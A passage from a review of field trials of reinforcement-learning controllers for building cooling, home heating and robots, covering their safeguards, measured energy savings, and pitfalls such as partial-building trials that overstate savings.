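Every command would also pass through fixed rules that the agent can't change. A valve could move by at most 10 percentage points per cycle, so going from closed to fully open would take at least 50 minutes. The rules would automatically remove the agent from control if its measured violation rate reached 60%. They would protect the valve from abrupt movements but protect the people in the room much less, since a slowly closing valve can still let the room overheat and 60% is a very late point to step in.

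The system has more safeguards against false readings. A second network, which forecasts temperatures, keeps learning while it runs, so faulty readings could make its forecasts less accurate. Ali and colleagues clip readings to a plausible range and fill in missing ones with that unit's usual reading for the time of day. They also cap the size of each update, so one bad reading can change the network only slightly, however wrong it is. The cap gives less protection against a sensor stuck at a plausible value, because the network updates every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and the small changes can add up.

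The team concluded from a 60-day replay of recorded data that the agent is fit to take control. They say the replay can't show whether the agent would do better than the existing controller, because the building never responded to the agent's choices. Finding out would require a trial in which the agent moves the valves.

### A month in an occupied house

Learned controllers have been tested for even less time in homes. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compared a learning controller with model predictive control (MPC) in an occupied house in Indiana, running each for about a month. Before that, all the peer-reviewed tests of RL for home heating and cooling that the team knew of added up to 43 days. Both controllers adjusted a heat pump's thermostat once an hour, while the manufacturer's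 software continued to run the heat pump itself.

RL cut the heat pump's weather-adjusted energy use by 20.9% compared with a constant setting (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%). MPC cut it by 18.1% (4.4% to 30.9%). The two ran in different winters and the intervals are wide, so the difference is weak evidence that RL saves more.

RL saved energy partly by keeping the house cooler. On one cold day the house was 1–2 °C below the temperature its occupants wanted. They reported discomfort three times under RL, once shortly after it started and twice around the middle of the month. The controller had an adjustable penalty for discomfort but no firm lower limit on the temperature.

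The sensors and the thermostat also differed from what the controller assumed. The controller measured the temperature of the air returning to the heat pump, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere. The controller planned how much power the heat pump should use, but the thermostat accepted only a target temperature in steps of 0.5 °C, so the actual power sometimes differed quite a lot from the plan. As the controller kept learning from this data, its model came to imply that sunshine cools the house. The controller still saved energy, which suggests that a controller for a slow and stable system can work with a fairly bad model.

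RL was easier to set up. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up the controller in another house would take about six days of work for RL and nine for MPC, including four days in each case to install and commission the equipment.

### How far to trust the savings

The house test is unusual because it compared the learning controller with a strong competitor. The chiller trials showed that learning can beat hand-written rules, but they didn't compare it with other ways of optimising a plant. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes a test by Silvestri and colleagues that shows how much the choice of competitor matters. In simulation, their agent used 29% more energy than an ideal MPC controller to achieve similar temperature control. In a real building, over two months of summer cooling, it controlled the temperature 68% better than the best rule-based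 controller without using more energy.

A trial that covers only some of a building's rooms can also overstate savings. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) gives an example in which a new controller lets one quarter of a building get cooler in winter. Heating that quarter costs $1.83 less over five days, a saving of 18%. But heat leaks into it from the other rooms, so heating them costs $1.21 more. The true saving is $0.62, or 1.5% of the building's bill.

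An earlier review covered 80 papers on field tests in commercial buildings. Khabbazi and Kircher report that 46 of those tests controlled only part of a building, and that none of the 46 accounted for this heat flow when reporting savings. The error should matter less for the cooling systems above, because the chiller trials controlled whole plants and the measurements in China covered every cooling unit in the room, including those still under conventional control.

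### Trial or routine service?

Most of these systems ran as supervised tests:

| System | What the policy decides | How it handles limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Setpoints for a chiller plant | Rejects actions that it predicts will break a limit | Two supervised trials of three months |
| Meta | Amount of air from the supply fans | Trains in a simulator to stay within temperature limits | Pilot from 2021, wider roll-out under way in 2024 |
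| Zhan and colleagues | Fan speeds and valve openings | Penalty in the reward | Over 2,000 hours of experiments |
| Mulayim and colleagues | Thermostat setting | Price on discomfort | One month in one house |
| Ali and colleagues | Valve openings | Fixed limits on valve movement | Shadow mode |

Meta's system comes closest to routine use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the chiller trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting roll-out. It also does not count Google's data-centre cooling system as RL without a public primary source that identifies it as such. Luo and colleagues offer some evidence that it was RL, since they describe the core of their own algorithm as similar to the one that cooled Google's data centres.

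### Faster machines can't hand over so easily

A cooling controller that acts every five minutes makes 24,000 decisions in 2,000 hours, which leaves people time to step in. A robot that acts every 20 ms makes as many in eight minutes, too quickly for anyone to review them. Hours of safe operation in a server room are therefore weak evidence of how a similar policy would perform on a robot.

Returning control to an older controller is also harder on a fast machine. A chiller plant can go back to its rules at almost any moment because water temperatures change slowly. A quadrotor has to switch while its backup controller can still recover it in flight, so the one in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* needed look-up tables of safe states and actions. Of the systems discussed here, this quadrotor relied most directly on a published safety method.

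Robot teams have also made more use of constrained learning. For example, As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a race car and a Go1. Those robots had good simulators, and mistakes on the real machines would have been expensive. The chiller team, by contrast, had no simulator, and its plant could tolerate small mistakes. But the robots have a much shorter test record, with no more than ten trials per policy.

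A policy that stops learning before deployment can't correct a sensor's bias the way the chiller agent did. This may be why the plasma controller that Sorokin and colleagues ran on DIII-D misplaced part of the plasma's boundary. The controller received the raw magnetic signals without the correction that the conventional software applies. Giving it the corrected signals might have prevented the error.
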